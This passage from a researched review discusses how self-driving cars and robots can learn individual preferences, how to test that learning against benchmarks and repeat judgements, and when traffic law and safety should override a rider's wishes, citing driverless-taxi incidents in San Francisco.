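On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, though the difference was significant in only two of the four individual tests. In another test, several students had driven even more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own in at least one test, so the other six apparently rated their own style highest every time. One student, unknowingly watching their own driving, said that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

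The students also rated how similar each style was to their own. In each test, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between the style they preferred and the style they thought was their own was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the style they thought was their own and their actual style was only 0.40.

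Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the same interview asked people to rate how much they liked a ride and how similar it was to their own driving, so liking a ride may also have led them to assume that it was similar. In either case, a recording of their actual driving is a poor guide to what they want. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the roughly 60 data points in the main statistical test came from only 15 people.

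### Do later studies agree?

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a much more realistic simulator in Germany, with a real car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. They first steered along a winding country road while the car controlled the speed, and thought they were only getting to know the route. They then rode along the same road while the car steered in four different styles, in clear weather and in rain.

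| Style | How the car steered | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | gently, moving away from oncoming trucks | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Lane-centred | along the middle of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Replay | as the passenger had steered | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sporty | cutting corners and turning harder | 5.80 | 5.73 |

The passive style scored significantly higher than the replay on both measures, so the study didn't confirm that people prefer their own style. Only 18 per cent clearly recognised the replay as their own steering. But a replay reproduces a person's mistakes as well as their style, and half the participants had never driven a simulator. They may have disliked their own clumsy steering rather than the line they were trying to take. The lane-centred style also scored higher than the replay on average, although people rarely keep strictly to the middle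 of the lane on real roads.

Two other simulator studies avoided this problem by letting people choose settings for the car. In *From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove, then chose the gap that an automatic cruise control should leave to the car ahead. They generally wanted a larger gap than they had left themselves, but this depended on their driving style.

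*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) compared 14 people's motorway driving with the automated driving they chose on a touch screen. The automated driving was slower and smoother, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The speed and gaps are more useful results, because a computer will probably steer and accelerate more smoothly than a person at almost any setting. All 14 drove manually first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

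Surveys reach more people, but respondents can only imagine the ride. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), people's own driving averaged 0.48 and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.38. The gap is about two thirds of the standard deviation in people's own scores, so it is noticeable but smaller than the usual variation between drivers. Men described their own driving as more aggressive than women did, and they also wanted the car to drive more aggressively.

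One group in the survey did seem to want a match. Among people who trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the two scores didn't differ significantly. This alone doesn't prove that they were the same, but a separate study found a similar pattern. Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written descriptions of journeys and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. They fitted this line to the answers:

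car's preferred speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

with speeds in kilometres per hour and trust on a scale from 1 to 5. People with the least trust therefore wanted the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they would, while those with the most trust wanted almost exactly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15 per cent of the variation, so it is far from the whole story.

All these studies found that people, on average, want a car to be more cautious than they are. The findings differ on whether people want the style they believe is their own. Basu and colleagues' students preferred the style they believed was theirs, while Craig and Nojoumian's respondents wanted something more cautious than the driving they described as their own. This is possibly because the students had only four styles to choose from, so there may have been nothing slightly more cautious than the one they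 took for their own. Haselberger and colleagues describe the earlier research as inconclusive and cite several studies in which people did prefer their own style.

The four simulator studies have only 89 participants between them, too few to show which kinds of people want a car that drives as they do. But they are enough to show that how closely a car matches a person's driving is different from how much that person likes it, which matters for systems judged on resemblance, such as Wang and colleagues' personalised car. *MAVERIC* (2023) takes a sensible middle course, describing a system that learns a person's own style and can then make it more or less aggressive. The study found that people's views of their own driving may help predict how large the change should be.

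### Why would a passenger want something different?

One likely reason is that passengers have less control. A driver who takes a bend quickly knows when they will brake, but a passenger has to hope that the car will. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was in control. The results on trust fit this explanation, since the gap almost disappears among people who are confident in the car's ability. They also suggest that preferences could change as people get used to self-driving cars, so a car that learned someone's preferences in their first week might drive too cautiously for them a year later.

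People also misjudge their own habits, as both replay studies found. Someone who believes they leave plenty of room may be unpleasantly surprised by a car that copies the gap they actually leave.

A demonstration also reflects what a person is able to do. Delmas and colleagues cite a study in which younger people preferred a familiar driving style, but older people, whose driving had been affected by age, preferred one that tended to be faster than their own. If they drove slowly because driving had become harder, their speed reflected their ability more than their wishes, and a car that copied them would drive slowly without needing to.

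### Parking for yourself and being dropped off

These studies are about driving style, so applying them to where a car stops is an inference. Still, skill and circumstances probably matter at least as much in parking as in driving style.

Suppose a driver who dislikes reversing passes a tight space 5 metres from the door and takes an easy one 25 metres away. If she loses one point for each metre she walks, as Dora does, avoiding the manoeuvre must be worth at least 20 points to her. A car that ignores the manoeuvre will infer that she likes walking or something else about the distant space. It will then keep parking 25 metres away, although it could reverse into the near space with no effort from her.

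The car could instead assume that

value of a space to the driver = value of the space to a passenger − effort of parking there

and leave out the effort when it does the parking. To learn the two parts separately, it would need demonstrations on streets where the nearest spaces aren't always the hardest to get into. Otherwise, distance and difficulty would be as hard to separate as shade and quiet. Asking for a reason would help too, since "I didn't want to reverse" explains the choice immediately. She could also point to a place in a picture, which requires no parking skill.

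Circumstances can mislead the car in the same way. Someone may park their own car under a tree to keep the seats cool, but cool seats don't matter to them if a taxi drops them off and leaves.

For driving style, a car could copy the person's driving and make it a little more cautious. No equally simple correction works for stopping places. The driver who hates reversing would want the car to stop closer to the door than she does, but a confident driver who squeezes into a gap beside the door might not want an unfamiliar car to try it.

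### Learning from corrections during the ride

A car can avoid part of this problem by learning from what people do while it is driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system that controls a car's speed. When a driver presses a pedal, the system changes its planned speed for that stretch of road to roughly the average of its old planned speed and the driver's speed. If it planned to do 80 km/h and the driver sped up to 90, it will do about 85 next time. It also starts the change a little earlier than the driver did, because people tend to react late.

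In a simulator study with 43 people, average satisfaction rose from 3.69 out of 5 with the ordinary system to 4.27 with the one that learned. People overrode the ordinary system for 55 per cent of their driving time and the learning one for 23 per cent. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The system also learned from accidental corrections, which people found irritating and difficult to undo.

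A taxi passenger could similarly say "a bit further" or "stop here". These corrections would be better evidence of what they want as a passenger than a record of where they park their own car. But the corrections would still depend on what the passenger had noticed, so they wouldn't mention a free space around the corner that they couldn't see.

### Why not just ask people to set it?

A more direct solution is to give people a control. Even Liu and colleagues, who expect people to want their own style, let the user set the driving style by entering a number. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) compared such a control with a system that infers the style from people's choices. People using the control clicked a point in a square to set a combination of speed and distance from other cars. With the other system, they repeatedly picked the better of two simulated drives, which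 were chosen to be informative.

| Participants | Average attempts by clicking | Average attempts by choosing between drives | Preferred clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people without practice | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 other people, after 10 minutes' practice with each method | 2.1 | 3.9 | 9 of 10 |

The difference in attempts was significant only for the people who had practised. Some of them found the choices frustrating because neither drive was what they needed. A person who wanted to go faster with a smaller gap might have to choose between a faster drive with a larger gap and a slower drive with a smaller gap. But some people in the group without practice preferred to watch two drives and pick one.

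Nemlekar and colleagues gave every participant a target speed and distance to reach. Their study therefore shows that people with a little practice can reach a known setting faster by clicking, but not that they know which setting they would enjoy. Someone who can't name a comfortable following distance may still recognise one, so choosing between two drives could work better for them. Nemlekar and colleagues recommend direct control for people who often want to change the style, for example when running late, and suggest that questions may suit people who want to set it once.

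Direct control works only if the right control exists, and there is no control for "good place". A taxi could offer a slider for the longest acceptable walk, which might be enough for Dora. Sam would also need to say how much further he would walk for shade, and he may never have thought of that as a number. Adding more controls soon becomes a lot of work. In the version of PECAN that Nemlekar and colleagues tested, someone has to demonstrate and label every combination of extremes, which means four combinations for two dimensions, eight for three and 16 for four.

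People may still want some say in where a car stops. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) reports a survey of 126 people who rated how much autonomy a car's assistant should have. They would give it less autonomy in choosing a parking space than in providing weather updates or adjusting the lighting.

Demonstrations and direct controls could work well together. For example, a taxi could show each limit in a SYNAPSE program as a slider. The driver who hates reversing could then see that the car had learned to park up to 25 metres from the door, and change the limit to 5 metres.

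## How can anyone check that a robot has learned this person's preference?

Only Dora can say whether a car has learned the right limit for her, but she can spare perhaps half an hour, may answer the same question differently next week, and may want something else by next year. Researchers have at least a partial remedy for each of these problems, but most studies use only one or two of the remedies.

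### Asking the same person twice

Suppose Sam marks the good stopping places in a set of street pictures, then marks the same pictures again a week later without seeing his first marks. The two sets overlap by 60 per cent, measured as IoU. A program that overlaps with his marks by 55 per cent is then close to the limit of what anyone could learn from his marks. Without the second set, 55 per cent would look like a poor result.

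The limit can be higher than 60 per cent, because a program's answer doesn't vary from day to day as Sam's does. Sam might always mark the same 50 squares of a picture and, on any given day, about half of another 100. Two of his attempts will then overlap by about 60 per cent, but a program that marks all 150 squares will overlap with each attempt by about 67 per cent.

People can label physical facts very consistently. In *RoboInF* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, an annotator marked landmarks in recordings and marked some of them again at least 24 hours later. Of the 24 landmarks that the annotator identified both times, 22 were marked in the same video frame, and for those 22 the two clicks were on average 1.31 pixels apart.

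People don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two robot videos again, so even a program that has learned a person's preferences can't predict every answer. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) showed 42 people pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans and asked which video was better. Each person judged 105 different pairs, plus 10 unannounced repeats. With an ordinary interface, people gave the same answer to a repeat 79 per cent of the time, while random answers would have matched half the time. If every pair was equally difficult, a program that always predicted the person's usual answer would be right 88 per cent of the time. If people were certain about some pairs and guessed on the others, it would be right at most 79 per cent of the time.

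Agreement was lower in a study of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when 10 people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of them. The rate was 59 per cent when their first preference had been slight, which implies 74 per cent for the rest. Close decisions are unstable in general. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people chose twice between two risky options that they found almost equally attractive, and 71 per cent made the same choice both times. Testers can therefore ask people how strong their preferences are and report the close decisions separately, which for a taxi are also the decisions where a mistake matters least.

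Lyu and colleagues raised repeat agreement to 89 per cent with a screen that highlighted unusual features of each movement and suggested a break when someone became inconsistent. Labelling took 31 minutes instead of 23. But highlighting these features may also have influenced what people cared about. Someone who had never considered how near the can came to the edge of the table might start judging by that once it was highlighted. People's confidence in their answers didn't differ significantly between the two screens, so asking them how sure they are can't replace asking the same questions again.

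An easier check of Sam's consistency takes only one session. If Sam prefers A to B and B to C, he shouldn't prefer C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting these inconsistencies, so that annotators don't have to judge the same items twice. One consistent set of three is weak evidence, because someone answering at random would be consistent three times out of four. The check also misses preferences that are consistent on one day but different the next.

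Nobody appears to have tested whether people label stopping places the same way twice. In Modak and colleagues' small comparison, people's own programs scored about 75 on their labels, but without a repeat test we can't tell how much is left to learn.

### Personal, or just sensible?

A program can score well on Dora's labels because it has learned what nearly everybody wants, such as keeping out of the road. Running other people's programs on her labels shows how much of the score comes from these shared preferences. If her own program scores 75 and the others average 70, only 5 of the 75 points come from learning what is particular to Dora.

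Each person's program has to be tested on both people's labels, because one program may be better overall. In this invented example, Dora's program scores 8 points higher than Sam's on Dora's labels.

| | Dora's labels | Sam's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dora's program | 80 | 74 |
| Sam's program | 72 | 70 |

Dora's program beats Sam's even on Sam's own labels. Averaged over both people, a person's own program scores 75 on their labels and the other person's program scores 73, so matching the program to the person adds 2 points. Dora's program is mostly better for both people, perhaps because she gave clearer reasons.

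How much a personal part can add depends on how much people differ. Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, asked people to score simulated scenes of a robot crossing a room with people in it. Four of them scored 200 scenes twice. The table shows average agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

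| Statement that people scored | Agreement with themselves | Agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| The robot disturbs nobody | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The robot heads for its goal efficiently and disturbs nobody | 0.74 | 0.66 |

People agreed with each other less about efficiency, but their own judgments of it were also less consistent. The gap between their agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other was therefore smaller, which left less for a personal model to fill.

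Individuals differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the first statement, two of the four people agreed with each other almost as well as with themselves (0.85 against 0.88), so either could have used the other's model. A third person agreed with themselves at 0.81 but with the others at only 0.56 to 0.63. A personal model would be worth building for that person, and a study that reports only the average benefit could miss this individual benefit. Bachiller and colleagues also gave everyone guidelines, for instance that a robot is more disturbing the closer it gets, which probably made the four people agree more.

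The cross-user test is easy to leave out. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked 10 people which of five robot actions they would prefer in each of 1,800 scenes, and let them choose more than one. They sensibly treat differences between people as preference and only inconsistency in one person's answers as noise. Each person judged 20 scenes twice, and the overall results give more weight to people who answered more consistently. All 18 vision-language models they tested predicted people's choices better when given a profile of the person, by up to 17 points out of 100.

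That gain may have little to do with the person. For every combination of person and model, Zhang and colleagues report the result from whichever of ten profile versions scored highest. Their measure also rewards a model for naming more actions, because half of the score depends on naming at least one that the person chose. By their formula, a model that named all five actions every time would score about 77 or more, while the best real model scored 75. In their worked example, adding the profile led a model to name three actions instead of one. Giving each model somebody else's profile would show how much of the gain depends on using the person's own.

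### Does it drive like you?

For driving style, researchers can compare the car's movements with the person's own instead of asking for judgements. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, called Person2Drive, in *Driving Like Yourself*. Fifty people drove four routes of about a kilometre each in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 55 hours. The repeats serve the same purpose as Sam's second set of marks, because they show how much one person's driving varies on the same road.

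Dong and colleagues describe driving with ten numbers, including measures of acceleration. They chose the ten that differed most between drivers. To compare two sets of drives, X and Y, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

The similarity of two drives is close to 1 when their numbers nearly match and falls towards 0 as they differ. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among Dora's drives, 0.9 among Sam's, and only 0.5 between hers and his. Then MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8, and MMD is about 0.89. If her drives were as similar to his as to each other, MMD would be zero. The final score, 1 / (1 + MMD), is 1 when there is no difference and 0.53 for Dora and Sam.

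MMD compares whole distributions, so it can detect differences that averages hide. If Dora always brakes moderately, while Sam brakes gently on half his drives and hard on the other half, their average braking is the same, but MMD still distinguishes their driving styles.

| Comparison | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| One driver's drives with each other | 0.941 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
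| The standard automated car with a driver | 0.665 |
| The personalised car with its own driver | 0.680 |

The measure clearly distinguishes people, but the personalised car resembled its driver only about as much as a stranger did. Its improvement over the standard car was statistically reliable but closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the standard car's score and the score for the driver's own consistency. Automated cars may differ from all human drivers in ways that lower this score, so it would help to know whether each personalised car was more like its own driver than like other drivers. Dong and colleagues compared the personalised cars with each other and found that they drove differently, but this doesn't show that each car was closest to its own driver.

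In a separate study, 50 people compared the personalised car with the standard one, and 76 per cent preferred the personalised one on one route and 72 per cent on the other. Dong and colleagues take this as support for their measure. But the personalised car's general driving score also rose from 58 to 70, and that improvement alone could explain why people preferred it.

*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a much coarser description, labelling nearly 30,000 real driving scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative. A set of rules and a vision-language model each suggest a label. The scene is labelled aggressive if either suggests it, conservative if both do, and normal otherwise. People check the difficult cases. The score for a car's driving then depends on the label. In an aggressive scene, for example, the car may accelerate 20 per cent harder than normal before it loses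 points for comfort, and in a conservative scene the limit is 20 per cent stricter.

The style labels describe scenes, so they can't show what any one driver is like across different situations. Matching the label to the scene also seems to add little to the score. Hao and colleagues' best model scored 79.3 without style labels and 84.1 with the right label for each scene. With the "aggressive" label in every scene it still scored 83.0, and with "conservative" in every scene it scored 83.9, so at least three quarters of the gain remained when the label was the same everywhere. Hao and colleagues tried finer labels, but these often overlapped or were ambiguous. Dong and colleagues avoid that problem by treating each driver as a separate style.

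Both benchmarks score a car on how closely its driving matches past driving, so a car with a perfect score could still be less cautious than its passenger would like. These scores show whether a system can pick up individual habits, but only the passenger can say whether it should reproduce them.

### Doing the job and doing it the right way

A robot can fail a person by not doing the job at all or by doing it in a way they don't like, and a single score can't separate the two. Li and colleagues therefore report two scores for the 312 simulated household tasks in LIBERO-PeRM. One is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The other is the average of

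(1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) × satisfaction

where satisfaction is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, depending on how well the robot followed the preference. Software computes it from measurements such as the arm's distance from an object that the user wanted it to avoid. The results below are for π0.5, the strongest of the six models that Li and colleagues tested.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Preference score |
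|---|---|---|
| No preference training, preferences about movement | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| No preference training, preferences about technique | 100% | 25.0% |
| No preference training, preferences about the target | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Trained on demonstrations, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Trained on demonstrations, unfamiliar layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

In the first two rows, the preference score is exactly a quarter of the completion rate. The model probably received a quarter of a mark for each task it completed without following the preference, so a score of 25 is not evidence that it learned the preference.

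The preference scores in the first and last rows are similar (24 and 28), but for different reasons. The untrained model almost always did the job, but without taking the person's preference into account. The trained model in an unfamiliar layout usually failed at the job, but when it succeeded it earned about three quarters of the available marks. The two cases need different fixes, and an engineer couldn't tell that from the preference score alone.

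The separation fails for preferences about the target, such as which mug to use. Each of the six untrained models got the same score in both columns for these preferences, which suggests that choosing the wrong object counted as failing the task. A preference for B over A also concerns the target, so a test for taxis would have to count any safe, legal stop at the right building as a success and score the choice of place separately.

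Li and colleagues also trained the model on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then tested it on the second alone. The model completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks and never satisfied the second preference. This would be like a car learning from stops near the door and from shaded stops near the door, then failing when a rider asks only for shade.

The benchmark leaves out preferences that a robot has to infer from past behaviour or other non-verbal signals, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could learn anything from Sam's driving. It also leaves out preferences that change, and no real users lived with the robot.

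### When the person sets and marks the exam

In Modak and colleagues' comparison between people, each person gave the demonstrations, explained them and then labelled the test pictures. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else can say what that person prefers, but it makes the test partly circular. If Sam says "shade" but really wants quiet, he will probably mark the shaded places in the test pictures too, because he believes his own explanation. The pictures don't show how noisy a place is, so he has no chance to notice the mistake, and the program gets an excellent score despite having learned the wrong preference.

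The best remedy is to make the test as different from the teaching as possible. Sam could choose between real stops on another day, including some that have shade or quiet but not both. Nobody should show him the program first, because he may adopt its rules as his own.

Computer-generated tests can be circular too. In LIBERO-PeRM, the same software produces the demonstrations and the rules for scoring them, so a robot might score perfectly by learning the software's definition of "keeping away from the stove". Li and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the demonstrations and preferences, and the raters found both fairly realistic. That is reassuring, but they were judging whether somebody might want such behaviour, which is easier than saying whether they want it themselves.

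### Can other people judge for the rider?

Outside judges would save the rider's time and remove the circularity, but they bring their own preferences. *See2Refine* (2026) had people rate signals that automated vehicles could give with a pair of eyes or a light bar. Agreement between raters was 0.131 for the eyes and 0.087 for the light bar, where 1 means full agreement and values near 0 mean hardly any. One person's rating was almost useless for predicting another's. Part of the disagreement may come from how people use a rating scale, since one person's 8 can be another's 6. Asking which of two options is better avoids that problem, but raters' tastes would still differ.

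Outsiders are much more reliable on the factual part. They can check whether a stop is legal, how far it is from the door and whether it was in the shade at four o'clock. They can also judge whether two drives look alike, as the evaluators did for Wang and colleagues' personalised car. Outsiders could sensibly answer all these questions, leaving the rider's half hour for the one only the rider can answer.

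### Good marks on familiar streets

A model's scores in familiar places don't reliably predict its scores in unfamiliar ones. In LIBERO-PeRM, the trained model's preference score fell from 82 to 28 when the layout changed, and some of the networks that Modak and colleagues tested lost most of their accuracy in another part of the same campus. A better test uses whole neighbourhoods that were kept out of training. Keeping out random pictures isn't enough, because a test picture may show the same wall as a training picture taken ten metres further along.

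With the number of demonstrations fixed at about 2,250, Li and colleagues' model learned preferences better from five layouts than from two. So a rider who is willing to give 20 examples should probably give each one on a different street.

### Preferences that change

If Sam gives different answers in March and June, he may have been careless, or he may have changed his mind. Telling these apart takes more than one repeat, at different intervals. Suppose he gives the same answer 85 per cent of the time after a week and 70 per cent after three months. The inconsistency after a week mostly reflects carelessness and close decisions, and the further drop suggests that his preferences changed. The first interval shouldn't be much shorter than a week, or he may remember what he said.

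Sometimes a preference appears to change because the program is missing a condition. If Sam wants shade in July and sun in January, his preference is stable and the program needs a rule about temperature. Modak and colleagues suggest giving recent examples more weight, but in this case that would make the car adjust a few weeks late every season.

Such weighting also loses scarce data. If Sam gives one example a week and the weight of each example halves every four weeks, his examples together will never count for more than about six new ones, however long he continues. It might be better to keep the old examples at full weight until a repeat test shows that his preferences have changed, and then ask him what is different.

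Asking people what they prefer can change their answers. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a study by Shiell and colleagues in which 92 people in Australia valued different states of health three times in five weeks. There was some evidence that individual answers varied less with repetition, and the researchers suggested that taking part had helped people recognise their own values. In interviews that Lyu and colleagues held before building their system, one person first insisted that the robot mustn't knock a can over, but cared less after seeing that the robot could pick up a fallen can. That was a reasonable response to new information, and a good reason to show people a wide range of examples before recording anything.

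A robot can also shape the preference it is supposed to learn. Suppose the car always drops Sam off in the sun near the door. After a month he stops complaining, and the car treats his silence as approval. He may have discovered that he likes the shorter walk, or he may have given up. In both cases his record looks the same and the number of corrections falls.

The car could distinguish them by occasionally offering him the shaded place again, with no extra charge or delay. If he declines it after trying both, he would probably stand by the change. If he takes it at once, the car had only worn him down. Comparing riders whose cars learn with riders whose cars don't also helps, since both groups will get used to automated taxis but only one will have a car that adapts. None of the studies in this section makes that comparison over months, so how much robots influence preferences in practice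 is an open question.

### A test for the stopping-place car

These remedies fit together into one test, which a research group could run with about 20 riders who have no connection to the project.

1. **Teaching.** Each rider first looks at a varied set of streets. They then show where they would want a taxi to drop them on 20 different streets, giving a reason if the method needs one. They answer as passengers, so that their parking skill doesn't matter. The researchers then fix the program and make no further changes.
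2. **Questions.** A week later, the riders watch 60 short videos with sound, filmed in another neighbourhood. Each shows one possible stop, and they say whether they would be happy to get out there. The researchers choose the stops so that shade, noise and distance vary separately and about half are likely to be acceptable.
3. **Repeats.** After another week, they answer 20 of the same questions again.
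4. **Comparison.** The researchers run every rider's program on every rider's answers. They also run a program trained on all the other riders together, and a simple rule such as "the nearest legal place to the door".
5. **Rides.** On streets where a rider's own program and the pooled program choose different places, the taxi drops the rider at each on separate trips, in random order. The rider isn't told which program chose which, and says which stop they would rather have next time.
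6. **Follow-up.** Three months later, the riders answer the questions again. In the meantime, half have used a car with their own program and half a car with the pooled one.

People took 12 to 16 seconds per pair of videos in Lyu and colleagues' study, so the 80 answers in steps 2 and 3 should take around 20 minutes. The rides are harder to keep simple. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people experienced each automated ride twice and turned a knob throughout to show how risky it felt. One person misunderstood the knob and two others seem to have forgotten it until the end, so the researchers discarded the knob data from all three. Asking one question after the second trip would provide less information, but people would be less likely to misunderstand it or forget to answer.

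The scores from steps 3 and 4 have to be read together. These invented results for three riders show the share of answers that match.

| Own program | Other riders' programs | Pooled program | Rider's own repeats | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 66% | 71% | 85% | The program has learned a lot about this rider |
| 76% | 75% | 77% | 86% | The program chooses sensible stops but has learned nothing personal |
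| 68% | 61% | 64% | 69% | The rider is undecided, and more examples won't help much |

The second rider's program scores higher than the third's, although it has learned less about its rider. A study that reported only the first column would rank the two programs in the wrong order.

Twenty riders would be enough to detect a fairly large average benefit, but testing a single rider is much harder. For Dora's results alone to be convincing, she would have to prefer her own program's stop in about 15 of 20 comparisons, which would take 40 trips. Even if she tends to prefer it three times out of four, she would fall short of 15 in nearly 40 per cent of such tests.

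## When should law, safety or other people override the preference?

A car could pass every test of Dora's preferences and still drop her off in a bicycle lane, because those tests measure only what Dora likes. The stop also affects the cyclist who has to swerve into traffic, the driver behind and anyone trying to cross the road. Since they have no say in Dora's preference, it should at most decide which permitted place the car uses.

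### The bicycle lane, the hydrant and the ramp

Britain's Highway Code bans drivers from entering or parking in a cycle lane with a solid white line during its hours of operation, as the cycling site road.cc explained in 2026. If the line is broken, they must not block the lane "unless it is unavoidable". A self-driving car can follow the first rule with a good map, but to follow the second it has to judge whether blocking the lane is unavoidable. A rider's dislike of walking 30 metres surely doesn't make it so.

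Christopher White, who runs San Francisco's bicycle coalition, says that Waymo's driverless taxis pull into bike lanes "all the time". He says driverless-taxi companies defend this as what customers expect. Waymo disputes his account and told road.cc that its cars take the safest action available, often moving down the street or circling the block to find a suitable spot. If White is right, learning each customer's preferences more accurately would make the problem worse.

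In June 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo over a crash in which a passenger opened a taxi door into her. Her lawsuit alleges that the taxi was in a bike lane and that the system for warning passengers failed. Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation* describes such a system, which alerts passengers to approaching cyclists before they open the door, but a taxi stopped in a bike lane still blocks it even when the alert works.

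California's vehicle code generally forbids stopping within 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) of a fire hydrant unless a licensed driver is in the front seat and can move the car at once. A driverless taxi has no such driver. Blocking a hydrant is almost always harmless because fires are rare, but it does great harm when there is one. A car could learn from thousands of contented riders without discovering why it shouldn't stop there, so somebody has to give it the rule.

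Now suppose the passenger uses a wheelchair and can reach the pavement only by a kerb ramp. The taxi hasn't done its job if it leaves this passenger in the road, so a usable ramp is a requirement, not a preference, even though it concerns only one person. If the taxi learned the ramp as a bonus of 30 points, with one point lost per metre of travel, it would choose a place without a ramp whenever that saved more than 30 metres. The taxi also has to stop beside the ramp, not across it, or it will block the next wheelchair user.

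Driverless taxis often break parking rules. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. Fleet growth must explain part of the rise, and the totals don't show how many cars were dropping somebody off. In November, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that one of the taxis was driving around with a ticket on its windscreen.

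Cities can also remove the conflict by changing the street. According to Hoodline (2026), San Francisco's transport agency regards loading zones as the main way to reduce disputes over kerb space. A loading zone by the door would give Dora her short walk without blocking the cycle lane.

### Is an emergency stop a matter of preference?

The best place for an emergency stop seems to be mostly a question of safety, although Modak and colleagues treated it as a preference. If a tyre fails, the car should get out of the traffic, stay visible and leave room for a fire engine. Other people can check whether a place meets these requirements, while the passenger may be asleep or may not know what has gone wrong. In Modak and colleagues' small comparison, one person's emergency program also kept most of its usefulness when somebody else used it.

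Regulators treat it as a safety question too. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car has to make a "minimal risk manoeuvre". In the original version, it slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h, then the top speed for these systems, takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres to stop. The occupants can't choose where the car stops, which depends mostly on when it starts braking.

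A driverless taxi that stops where it is can create problems for other people. California's new rules for driverless cars were due to take effect on 1 July 2026. Three days later, Waymo cars stalled during San Francisco's holiday celebrations and added to severe gridlock. The mayor then asked for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

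*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that he also backed a proposal in Congress. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep driverless taxis from blocking first responders. A city supervisor wanted fines for cars that interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). All these proposals are meant to protect people outside the car.

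Still, several stopping places may be safe enough, and passengers can reasonably prefer different ones. Someone travelling alone at night may want a lit petrol station rather than an empty lay-by. The kind of emergency also matters. If the passenger feels sick and the car is working normally, the car usually has time to ask, and the passenger knows best how urgently they need to get out.

When the car is failing, nobody can answer questions in 4 seconds, so the car has to learn any preference in advance. That is a good reason to let people demonstrate emergency stops, provided the car uses what it learns only to choose among stopping places that are already safe enough.

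### Adding up or ranking

Engineers can combine a rule with a preference by adding their scores, so that a place loses a set number of points for breaking the rule, or they can rank the rule first, so that the preference counts only among places that satisfy it. Suppose place B, the shaded one that Sam likes, is in a bicycle lane, and the engineers set the penalty at 8 points.

| Place | In a bicycle lane? | Sam's reward | Reward after the penalty | Order if the rule comes first |
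|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | −5 | −5 | first |
| B | yes | +5 | −3 | ruled out |
| C | no | −15 | −15 | second |

With the penalty, the car still stops in the bicycle lane. If the penalty were above 10, the car would take Sam to A instead. But a rider who values shade at 60 points would get 35 from B, so the penalty would have to exceed 40 to change the stop.

The arbitrary scale of a learned reward makes this worse. Multiplying all of Sam's rewards by ten leaves his favourite place unchanged, but B's reward now exceeds A's by 100 points, so a penalty of 50 that was large enough before is now too small. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the difference between the learned rewards of any two places and setting the penalty above that limit, which amounts to ranking the penalty above the preference.

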